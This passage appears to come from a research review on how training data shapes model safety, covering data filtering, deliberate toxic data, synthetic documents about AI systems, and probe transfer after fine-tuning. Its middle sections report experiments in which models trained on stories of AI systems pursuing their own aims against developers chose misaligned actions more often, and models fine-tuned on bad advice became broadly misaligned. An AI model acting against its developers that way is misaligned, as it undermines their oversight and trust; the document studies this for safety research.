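O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on knowledge of biology. A skill may be harder to remove than a set of facts, because a model might reconstruct it from other knowledge, which it couldn't do with an arbitrary fact about a virus. Hacking, for example, relies heavily on ordinary programming and knowledge of computer networks, which a developer would have no reason to filter out. A model that understands how programs manage memory might work out how to exploit a memory bug.

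They draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. They examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained without toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They hypothesize that filtering is effective against precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small part of the data, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. Hacking seems to fall between the two.

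### Adding unwanted data on purpose

Some researchers have tried the opposite approach for propensities. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity badly, which makes toxic behavior harder to correct later.

Li and colleagues began with a toy experiment. Three generators each cycled through the same four symbols in a different order, which gave 12 distinct sequences. A small transformer with an internal state of only 4 dimensions had to predict them. Li and colleagues counted each sequence as a feature and defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute overlap between its direction and any other feature's. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among 12 directions of length 1 in 4 dimensions must be at least √(8/44) ≈ 0.43.

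They then varied how much data one generator contributed and trained ten models for each amount. When its sequences were rare, they were more entangled than the others. As their share grew, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8. This result, from a transformer that learns to predict sequences, agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that common features overlap less with others.

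In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained language models with about one billion parameters on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each step.

Probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the model trained with none. Accuracy averaged only about one percentage point higher across attention heads (the parts of an attention layer), but more heads had unusually accurate probes. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained on toxic text and 6 in the other.

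They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the text the models wrote in response to one of two sets of prompts.

| Correction | No toxic training text | 10% toxic training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
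| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. With steering, the benefit was greatest when toxic text made up 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher shares. Weak steering of the 10% model left less toxicity than strong steering of the clean model and did less damage to general language ability.

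The evidence that reduced entanglement causes this is weaker. If the toxic direction overlapped less with others, steering along it should disturb the rest of the model less. But steering of the same strength raised the loss on ordinary text by at least as much in the 10% model as in the clean one, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the 10% model and 0.28 in the clean one. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in the language models, where most of the other directions are unknown. The 4chan posts also increased the total amount of text and introduced a different style of language, either of which might have contributed to the effect.

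Training on toxic data made the uncorrected model more toxic, by 8 points on one set of prompts and 15 on the other, so an obvious objection is that such data teaches the behavior it is supposed to help prevent. Li and colleagues reply that few people use models without further training, so developers should judge the two stages together. This reply is less convincing for models with public weights, because anyone can remove the correction. Under attack by automatically generated prompts, the two uncorrected models produced harmful answers about equally often, 82% of the time with toxic data and 80% without. Strong steering lowered these rates to 38.5% and 46%, respectively.

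### Text about how AI systems behave

A model's behavior may also depend on how its training data describes AI systems. Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They left the data unchanged for one model and removed most text about AI for another. For the remaining two, they added artificial research papers, news articles and stories about AI systems in high-stakes situations, such as designing their own successor. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The AI systems behaved well in the documents added for one model, and pursued their own aims against their developers' wishes in those added for the other.

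The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any further training:

| Training data | Situations in the added documents | Situations from the textbook |
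|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behavior worked far better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained on filtered data had learned too little about such situations to identify what was wrong with the misaligned action. Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so they make the concept more common in the training data without presenting the harmful behavior as normal.

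Part of the difference remained after the models had learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples still chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged data. The good examples reduced average performance on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

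The experiment with bad examples addresses the objection that added data teaches the behavior. The added data did increase the behavior, but by only 6 points, and not at all in situations that the documents did not cover. After the later training, this model even chose misaligned actions less often than the model with unchanged data. Tice and colleagues relate this to Li and colleagues' argument that a model can more easily unlearn a behavior it knows well. However, the timing of such documents matters as well as their number. When Tice and colleagues added bad examples only near the end of training, the model remained more misaligned even after later training.

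It isn't clear how far these results apply to real behavior. Each question offers two options and takes a single answer, so a model could learn which option an AI assistant is expected to choose. Tice and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action in under 1% of cases when they asked it to be helpful and honest, and in 99% when they asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model can therefore recognize the aligned option without choosing it. When they trained their own four models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one with good examples.

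Tice and colleagues also did not examine the models' activations, so the documents may have given concepts such as "sabotaging an evaluation" clearer directions, or they may only have changed what the models associate with an AI assistant. More fictional examples of well-behaved AI systems helped much less, perhaps because most of a story is about other things, or because the stories took place in ordinary situations.

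### Whether later training can make up for rarity

After pretraining, developers can't easily change how often a concept appeared in the data, but they can give the concept a larger effect on the loss. A request's harmfulness may have had little effect on next-token prediction in web text, but it determines the correct response when a model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Later training also usually makes the concept more common. In the instruction data that Tice and colleagues used, about 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations, or 7%, concerned safety.

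The toy models suggest that importance and frequency have different effects on whether a network represents a rare feature. Importance multiplies every error on a feature, including false readouts when the feature is absent. In an earlier example, false readouts added six times as much loss as ignoring a rare feature. Making that feature 100 times as important multiplies both losses by 100, so the feature is still worth representing only if the network also gives it more space. More examples, by contrast, increase the loss from ignoring the feature and leave the loss from false readouts almost unchanged.

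Some evidence suggests that later training mostly uses representations that already exist. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for harmful requests on four families of base models, which have had only pretraining. Each probe had a similar AUC on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from its base model, although later training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. A readout along the original direction still recovers 82% of the length of a vector rotated by 35 degrees. The base models therefore represented much of what the probes used even before harmfulness became important for refusing requests.

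Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Training on preferred and rejected answers lowered toxicity by only 2.5 points in the model first trained without toxic text, and by 22 points in the model first trained with 10% toxic text. Both models received the same later training, so its effect depended on what they had learned before.

A modest amount of data late in training can have a large effect. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them examples of good AI behavior. After instruction training, it chose misaligned actions in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen ten times as many such examples throughout pretraining. This shows that a concept can affect behavior without being common from the start. But the concept was very common within the extra billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect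 of a concept's importance from the effect of its frequency.

No one appears to have measured directly whether later training gives a rare concept more space when its frequency stays the same. The models that O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues released would be a good starting point, because the models in each set share an architecture and differ mainly in selected training data. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same later examples, giving errors on the concept extra weight in only one of them. They could then compare how accurately probes detect the concept at a very low false-alarm rate, and how much changing activations along the concept's direction disturbs other behavior.
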